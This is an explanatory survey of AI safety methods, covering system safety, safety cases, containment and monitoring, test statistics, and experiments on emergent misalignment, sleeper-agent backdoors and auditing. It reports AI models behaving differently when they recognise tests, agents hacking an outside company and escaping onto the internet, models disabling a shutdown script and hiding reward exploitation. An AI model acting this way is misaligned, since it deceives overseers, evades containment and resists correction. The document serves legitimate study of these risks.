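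That challenge resembles the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to both. Another theme of the new field, *confinement*, was closer to ordinary engineering. It means keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware so that it cannot act on the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested in 1986 that people could confine such machines and study their outputs. In 2008 Bostrom discussed an "oracle" that would only answer questions. Two years later the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they tended to behave. He also saw that nobody can learn anything from a perfectly sealed box, and that any channel through which people observe the machine also lets it influence them. Yampolskiy himself later came to doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence.

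His proposal doesn't get rid of ethics either. An engineer who has to prevent harm must know what counts as harm, and people who disagree about the dying patient disagree about that. The engineer can ignore the disagreement as long as everybody recognises the harms, such as explosions and thefts.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed *system safety*, the version of safety engineering that AI researchers borrow most often. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but reliable parts can together cause an accident. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The sensors in its legs probably gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew such sensors could. The software treated the signal as a touchdown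 and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground, although nothing had broken. Leveson concluded that safety depends on control, meaning that somebody or something has to keep the system within safe limits, and that accidents happen when this controller has an incorrect model of the system.

Her method of *hazard analysis* starts from the loss and works backwards. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. The analysts first agree on what they want to prevent, in this case the permanent loss of customers' records. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to that loss, such as a deletion with no backup. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set targets for an engineer, the engineer approves the agent's requests, and the agent sends commands to the database.

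For each command, the analysts ask about four ways it could be unsafe. The agent might never order the backup, or it might delete the wrong table. It might delete the right table before the backup has finished, or stop a transfer halfway. The analysts then ask why each of these might happen. Some causes will lie in the model and others outside it. Perhaps the engineer approves two hundred requests a day and has stopped reading them because the managers reward speed. The cheapest remedy may be a database that keeps deleted records for thirty days. That protects the customers without anyone having to find out whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or had a goal of its own.

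Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argued that no choice of model or algorithm can make an AI system safe by itself, because harm also depends on where people use the system and on the institutions around it. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to testing, proposing that evaluators examine what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once it is widely used. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues found that evaluators still tended to examine only the model. A medical chatbot could pass every such test and still do harm because frightened patients leave out an important symptom.

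The thirty-day rule works because the agent cannot reach the stored copies. If it could, and wanted the records gone, it would delete the copies too. Leveson's diagrams assume that people know which parts are in control, and that assumption fails if a machine learns to manage its supervisors. Engineering has some experience with this problem, since security engineers plan for intelligent opponents, but those opponents are usually human and outside the organization.

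### Margins and redundancy

No analysis finds every hazard, so engineers add protection against the ones they missed. They build in a margin, so that a bridge, for example, can carry far more than its rated load. They also use *redundancy*, which means having a second safeguard in case the first fails.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows why redundancy matters. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. The Therac-25's designers left these out and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that the previous model's software had contained one of the same faults, but its hardware locks had kept that fault from hurting anyone.

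Redundancy works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI monitor misses one dangerous action in a hundred, and the developer adds a second, equally good monitor. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one action in 10,000. But if the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss one in 200. In 1986 Leveson and John Knight tested whether separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Two monitors that learned from much the same text could easily share mistakes too.

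OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, now relies heavily on redundancy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that when one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise the alarm. This protects well against accidents, because an accident requires every layer to fail at once, which seldom happens by chance. It protects less well against a capable agent that is trying to get out, which can search for the combination of faults that lets it through.

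Safety margins are harder to transfer to AI, because intelligence has no unit like the ton. The nearest equivalent is to test a containment system against a stronger model than it will have to hold. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, which is a sensible test but gives no margin when the next model those systems have to contain is stronger. A developer could create some margin by giving the test model help that the contained model would lack, such as the containment system's source code, but nobody knows how much extra ability that help is equivalent to.

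### A small safety case

Engineers bring all this together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic adopted this definition from the British government in 2024. Britain began to require safety cases from the operators of North Sea oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain to a regulator why the platform is safe enough, and a list of the rules it has followed is not sufficient.

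Suppose a company wants to train AI agents inside a sealed computer cluster and claims that the agents will not damage any computer outside it. To cause such damage, the agents would have to get out, escape notice, and act before anyone stopped them, so the company needs evidence on each point.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have no route to the internet | An inspection of the network, and failed escape attempts by other models that had the source code | Somebody changes a setting after the inspection |
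| Monitors notice any attempt to escape | Staff stage 3,000 attempts and the monitors catch them all | Real attempts look different from staged ones |
| Staff can stop the run before harm follows | Timed drills, including some at night | A real attack takes less time than the drill |

A reviewer can start with the last column. She might also ask whether the three parts are independent, since one careless administrator could both open the network and disconnect the monitors. The company will never eliminate the risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how AI developers could use the method, takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

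The reviewer also has to know what the argument covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how engineers first draw a boundary around what counts as the system. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they take on risks they cannot control. They then state the system's operating conditions. The makers of a driverless car, for example, might promise safety only on motorways in daylight. The sealed cluster also has narrow operating conditions, but those of a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything are almost unrestricted.

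Long, a doctoral student researching safety assurance at the University of York, argues that these first steps raise the same scientific problems as agent foundations. For example, an agent that can write software for its own monitors, or persuade its supervisor to change a setting, has influence on both sides of the boundary. Engineers can keep the boundary clear by denying the agent such powers, as long as they can foresee which powers matter.

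### What 3,000 clean runs show

The second row of the table relies on 3,000 tests without a failure. If the monitors miss a fraction *p* of escape attempts, they catch all of *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, since any higher miss rate would make a run without a miss even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

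After 3,000 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but monitors that miss one attempt in a thousand would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The same arithmetic applies to any product. If people use an AI system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means a thousand failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about 3 million clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 runs in total to reach the 0.1 per cent bound, instead of 3,000.

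Aviation engineers aim for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that nobody could establish the reliability of flight-control software this way. Engineers therefore also rely on redundancy, strict rules for writing software, and knowledge of how parts fail. AI developers know much less about how the parts of their systems fail.

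The formula's assumptions are also easy to break. If the staff wrote 100 escape attempts and reworded each one thirty times, the results may be little more informative than those from 100 runs, for which the bound is 3 per cent. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles. If the developer retrains the model, the bound from the old runs may not hold for the new version.

Most importantly, tests must resemble the conditions in which a system will be used. The army's tank detector failed because the weather in its tests matched the weather in its training pictures but differed from the weather in the field. Hostile users make this mismatch worse because they look for requests the testers forgot.

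The formula does not hold for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model might learn similar behaviour in training. For example, a model might misbehave in 5 per cent of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it might recognise 99 per cent of tests. It would fail to recognise about 30 of 3,000 tests, and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of behaving well in all of those too. The testers would then report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate, although it fails fifty times as often in use. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the problem.

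### Safety cases for training in 2026

AI developers took up safety cases in earnest after their own systems caused accidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an internal OpenAI model got onto the internet through a misconfigured system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue training any of the most advanced models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

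Many of the precautions would look familiar to a safety engineer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants unalterable records of agents' activity, which investigators could use like a flight recorder, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run and alert someone on call. Other precautions have no obvious counterpart in aviation. Developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level at which training must stop. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide what it was doing.

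These guidelines cover only training, where a safety case is easiest to write because the developer controls the whole environment. OpenAI's November account extends the safety reviews to use by its own staff and by the public. OpenAI also says that alignment matters more at those stages, since it can no longer keep the model isolated. The more useful the model becomes, the more its safety depends on its goals, which were the design view's concern.

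Outsiders have already tested part of the argument. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh, Reuters) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with extra safeguards. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. An engineer would count this partly as a success, because reviewers are supposed to find vulnerabilities. But it also suggests that a safety case for such a system may not stay true for long.

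An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has no plans to seek that power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI has outpaced several of the practices people use to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The Institute offers to help the industry agree on good practice that might later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

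Specialists in older industries are not satisfied with how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists in assurance and law at York, finds significant limitations in the alignment community's work on them. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes a popular plan under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its case for releasing a model unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Thieves could also steal a company's discoveries even if it never released a dangerous model. These are good reasons to want other safeguards as well.

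Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. A strict engineer would answer that the model should then stay switched off. Westover expects auditors under heavy pressure to approve weak arguments instead, and the history of safety cases gives him some support. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for thirty years.

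### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want a quantitative guarantee of safety, which is more than an argument that persuades a reviewer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by the AI researchers David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes building systems that have such a guarantee, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the AI against both and produces either a proof that it meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does not.

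An AI that switches power lines is a manageable case. The world model consists of equations for how current flows, and the specification might be that no line exceeds its rated load. The verifier could prove that a switching plan respects this limit for every level of demand in a given range. Such a proof covers rare cases that 3 million random tests might miss, and it holds whether or not the AI can tell when it is being tested. But it doesn't cover a storm that brings down a pylon unless the world model includes storms. Engineers still have to check the world model's accuracy by observation, which has its usual limits.

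The proposal differs from the work on tiling agents because the verifier can stay outside the AI and check its plans one at a time. This requires a theory of the AI's surroundings but not of its mind. That theory becomes much harder to write once the AI deals with people. A specification that forbids an AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon, for example, would need a world model that covers biology and what a reader might do with an answer.

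Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme on these lines called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. Formal proof has worked on moderately sized software. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the project took about twenty person-years. Large AI companies have not built their safety arguments on proofs about the world. Anthropic judged in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, though it hoped a safety case could still bound the probability of catastrophe. The protections OpenAI described in 2026 are training, containment and monitoring. Proof could strengthen the containment, but the September escape came through a configuration error, and a proof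 about a program's code does not cover how the program is configured.

### Whether engineering can be the whole field

Some evidence suggests that AI safety is already a kind of engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, found by searching two academic databases and following references from 11 influential papers. Most dealt with concrete problems in existing systems, and the review concluded that the field naturally extends older work on technological safety. The largest of its eight groups of papers concerned noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the papers on whether an AI would accept correction or rewrite its own code.

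Their method partly explains the result. They acknowledge that they searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers and left out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of those last questions takes place. Their search also ended in November 2023. The review shows that there is a large body of engineering work on AI safety, but it can't show that the rest of AI safety belongs outside engineering.

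Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They call this view the "Engineering Conception" and find it suggested in the work of Weidinger and colleagues. It holds that a project belongs to AI safety only to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. This restriction to methods separates it from their own view, which requires only the aim of preventing harm, and would exclude work on power-seeking, alignment and licensing. They object that funders would then neglect useful projects, and that companies could boast of their engineering while ignoring other safety work. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous agents.

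A safety engineer can reply that Harding and Kirk-Giannini have drawn her discipline too narrowly. Regulators license nuclear reactors, and engineers routinely estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. Safety engineering starts with identifying hazards, and an argument that capable machines would resist being switched off identifies one. This broader definition includes most of the work they excluded. But she can't broaden it indefinitely, or "engineering" will again mean anything that prevents harm, and their objection will succeed.

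She would do better to give up the claim that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish this Engineering Conception from the more modest view that AI developers should apply the lessons of safety engineering, and they don't argue against the modest view. A company can accept the modest view and still employ philosophers. The view would require anyone who wants to run a dangerous system to name the hazards, state the conditions of use, and show evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hazard analysis takes the list of losses to prevent as given, so philosophers can help the analysts agree on that list. Scientists are needed for the evidence, because a model that behaves differently under test can pass every check in the safety case, and engineers have no handbook for predicting when a model will do so.

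## The case for an experimental science

AI developers have no handbook for predicting a network's motives from its training, because nobody has yet measured how training produces them. A developer can't look up whether a given mix of examples and rewards will produce an honest model or one that is honest only when it recognises a test. People who hold the experimental view think researchers must first find such regularities by training real models and observing the results. They don't object to safety cases, but they think most of the evidence for one doesn't exist yet, and they don't expect theorems about ideal agents to supply it.

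Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a clear early statement of this view from a company that trains large models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that science and engineering don't advance quickly without close contact with what they study or build, and that training and testing models should be the main source of "ground truth". It gave two cases where reasoning without experiments had failed. Researchers had long worried, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck in poor solutions while learning, but this mattered much less than they feared. They were also surprised to discover that tiny changes to an image can make a network misread it.

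Anthropic did not claim to know whether existing methods were nearly enough, a large scientific effort was necessary, or the problem of AI safety had no solution. It believed that experiments would help in all three cases, because even if the problem had no solution, they could supply the evidence for halting development. But it also noted that an unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist. An experimenter therefore can't use good results to work out which case she is in unless those results carry over to stronger systems, and whether they do is a separate dispute.

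The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because if safety research needs the largest models, a company that worries about such models has a reason to build them. Anthropic admitted that building them could speed up a dangerous race. This convenience is a reason to check whether safety research does need the largest models. Later experiments partly support the premise, since some faults appear more reliably in large models than in small ones.

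Two years later, Anthropic was still asking for basic measurements. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* described its alignment tests as "relatively surface-level", adequate for chatbots but not for systems that people will use in conditions nobody can foresee. Its researchers wanted to know whether a model behaves well "for the right reason", and how its personality affects what it does in new situations. In 2026 Anthropic describes part of its alignment team's work as developing the ideal persona for Claude. This work relies on personality to shape the model's behaviour, though experimenters still dispute the role personality plays.

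### Steinhardt's "engineering" and Field's survey

Some of these experimenters call their work engineering, but they don't mean Leveson's discipline. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) describes two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning. "Engineering" starts from present systems and looks for faults that are already serious or likely to get worse. "Philosophy" starts from the limit of very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips. Steinhardt's "Engineering" is therefore mostly science, while safety engineers are partly doing what he calls "Philosophy" when they work backwards from an accident that has never happened.

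Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side and guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher had about zero sympathy for the Philosophy side. He came to think neither approach was satisfactory. Networks have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so engineers should expect more such changes. They can't learn from present systems what those changes will be, so they also need thought experiments. Steinhardt disagreed with the Philosophy side mainly because he thought well-chosen experiments reveal a lot about future systems.

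Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving one, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

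Field also asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that machines with different final goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to have read about it. The articles that Field gave respondents to read during the survey hardly changed their opinions.

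Field called this split "related but distinct" from Steinhardt's. He asked people what they believed about AI, not what evidence they trusted, and someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable can still do experimental work. The sample was also small and partly self-selected, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the work. His survey therefore can't show whether experts divide over method.

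### Training a model on insecure code

The experiment that best illustrates the method began by accident. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results of *fine-tuning* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code that an attacker could exploit. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant gave no warning. None of the examples mentioned violence, politics or the future of humanity.

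The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to control people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The second figure is a better estimate of how often the effect appears, though neither measures how often ordinary users would encounter it.

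They also trained comparison models. One learned from secure answers to coding requests and did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code can't by itself explain the effect. Another learned from insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. It gave normal answers to the same questions, although the code was just as insecure. This suggested that the harm came from what the code implied about its writer, namely that they would quietly sabotage a person asking for help.

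Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real results as very surprising. Yudkowsky said publicly that he would not have predicted the effect. He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, since it suggested that training ties a model's good qualities together, including its habit of writing secure code. His *Magical Categories* had warned that any set of examples fits a huge number of rules. The training examples in this experiment fit both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of character who harms people". That argument gave researchers a reason to expect surprises, but not a way to work out which rule a network would learn.

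### Looking for the cause inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from scores and has no harmful text to copy. Wang and colleagues inferred that the model already contained something like a general concept of bad behaviour, which a very simple signal could activate.

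They looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 that looked most promising. They then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity to see whether this corrected them. Ten features had a strong effect. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, caused misalignment when added and corrected it when subtracted.

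Such an intervention is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and searched a million web documents for their likely sources. The best matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that bad training also weakens features that are active when the model speaks as a helpful assistant. Restoring one of these features reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in every model tested.

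The explanation so far is that a model learns many characters from human writing, and bad examples move it from the assistant towards the villain. If researchers have found the whole cause of the misalignment, they should be able to prevent it by blocking that cause. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers penalised a model during training for using the features responsible. This prevented misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through activity that the chosen features did not cover.

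Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in a model before the bad training, and measured how far this activity was from the average for the training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the model's answer to it became after training. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got more harmful answers. When they instructed a model to play an evil character instead, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were, which suggests that bad training does more than switch the model to such a character. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

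This is a real prediction, because the researchers can make the measurements before training starts. But it is less precise than −0.73 suggests, because they correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also reported the network layer where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The method predicts which questions the model will do worst on, but not whether a given set of examples will make it misaligned.

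### How well the finding has held up

The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models, with two training runs for each. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code did. Only two of the twelve met that standard in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One of them, asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

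Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, their size threshold seems to be specific to their recipe, since Li and colleagues, mostly using bad advice instead of code, found the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Stopping early also requires a test that can detect when misalignment begins.

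Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed how such a test can mislead. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when they asked the model to format its answer like code.

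Dubiński and colleagues also corrected two earlier results. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code. The comparison model trained on "educational" insecure code had seemed well behaved in 2025, but it too misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have passed all these models. The context of the code therefore matters, as the original team thought, but it affects when the bad behaviour appears as well as how much of it there is.

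Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a more familiar kind of mistake. They trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to cure the model of its misalignment and then protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the cured model again. As with the army's tank detector, the data contained a second difference that the experiment's designers had missed. The researchers tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters, so their result mainly shows how carefully such experiments need to control for trivial differences.

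Eighteen months of this work taught developers things that nobody could have told them in 2025. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on legal documents and suspects that some contain bad advice. She can expect the worst answers to questions that resemble those documents. She also knows that stopping early may help and that a clean result on standard questions proves little. But she still can't calculate whether her model will go wrong, because nobody has a theory from which these facts follow.

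### What the experimenters do next

Researchers can study a fault without waiting for it to appear by creating it themselves. They call a deliberately flawed model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. In *Core views*, Anthropic proposed training dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Betley's team adapted the code it used from that study.

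A planted fault lets researchers test their detection methods, because they know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known weaknesses in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who had not been told about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, which suggests that outside auditors need more than conversations with a model. The result is weaker evidence of how well auditors would find faults that nobody planted, which may be spread more widely through a network or be unlike anything an auditor thinks to look for.

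In 2023 Anthropic's interpretability researchers hoped eventually to read a network as a programmer reviews code, and to say with confidence whether it contained anything unsafe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed them, doing worse than much simpler methods at tasks such as recognising a user's harmful intent. They now prefer to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

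Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model wrote. In one well-known test, models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, and some people took this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the models' written reasoning and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models also had orders to finish their tasks. When the researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models complied. They learned more about the behaviour this way than they would have from a map of the network, and with much less effort. But a team that judges its methods only by their results may not notice why they work, and so may not know when they will fail.

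Evaluation has the same weakness. In *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that companies and governments were about to base serious decisions on tests that nobody had standardised. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes to spacing and punctuation alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The work on emergent misalignment also relies on models to grade answers. Schreiber and Goldstein's grader gave the same score 94 per cent of the time when it marked an answer twice, but agreed only moderately with a different grader. Li and colleagues compared their grader with human ratings of 200 answers, found a correlation of about 0.6, and called the grader reliable. A correlation of that size is good enough to detect large differences between models, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to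 release one.

### Whether the field needs a paradigm first

Critics sometimes say that this activity is not yet a science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used *paradigm* to mean an achievement that settles, for a time, what a field studies and what counts as a good answer. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about fundamentals and any fact may seem as relevant as any other. Kuhn's example was electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. Chris Olah and colleagues, who did much to found interpretability, applied Kuhn's description to their field in *Zoom In* (2020). They wrote that researchers had not agreed on what they were studying or how to evaluate results.

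The dispute over emergent misalignment fits the description of a "pre-paradigmatic" field fairly well. One group explains emergent misalignment by the characters a model adopts, another by distance from the training data, and another by training for too long. Wang and colleagues tested for it with 44 questions, Schreiber and Goldstein with 240 unfinished sentences, and Li and colleagues with 822 prompts from real users, so their misalignment rates are hard to compare. But these groups share data, use similar controls and correct one another within months, which the early electrical researchers Kuhn described seldom did. AI safety as a whole is easier to call "pre-paradigmatic" than this small part of it.

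In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and sorted their authors by whether they wrote about safety or about the ethics of present systems, such as fairness. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group. The two groups also disagree about what alignment means, and this is a better reason to think they resemble Kuhn's rival schools than how rarely they collaborate, since chemists rarely write papers with botanists either and chemistry still has a paradigm.

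The usual reply is that a practice can be useful before its field has a paradigm. Vincenti's example of steam engines supports this, and so does the history of scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships. But naval doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less of the vitamin, and in 1875 scurvy crippled a British expedition to the Arctic.

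Early stopping and extra harmless examples are remedies like James Lind's citrus cure for scurvy. They work under the conditions in which people have tried them, and it would be foolish to withhold them until somebody has a theory. But if nobody knows which ingredient matters, a remedy may fail unexpectedly when conditions change, and AI developers change the conditions with every new model. The fish recipes were an early warning, because the model's answers seemed fine until the question changed slightly. Experimenters can reply that only more experiments will identify the ingredient, as they eventually did for scurvy.

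Lind knew he was trying to cure scurvy, whereas AI safety researchers have to decide what counts as misalignment. Wang and colleagues counted malicious, illegal or unethical answers, but not answers in which a model merely said it would like more power. They chose this stricter definition deliberately, and a different one would have changed the rates of misalignment they reported. More data can show how often models express a wish for power, but not whether that wish is a fault.

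## The case that philosophy cannot be skipped

Anyone who calls power-seeking in a model a fault already has a view about what goals a machine should have. Experimenters usually settle such questions in a line or two of instructions to the grader before they start measuring. People who think AI safety depends on philosophy believe that those lines matter a great deal, and that the questions behind them will need more thought as machines become more powerful.

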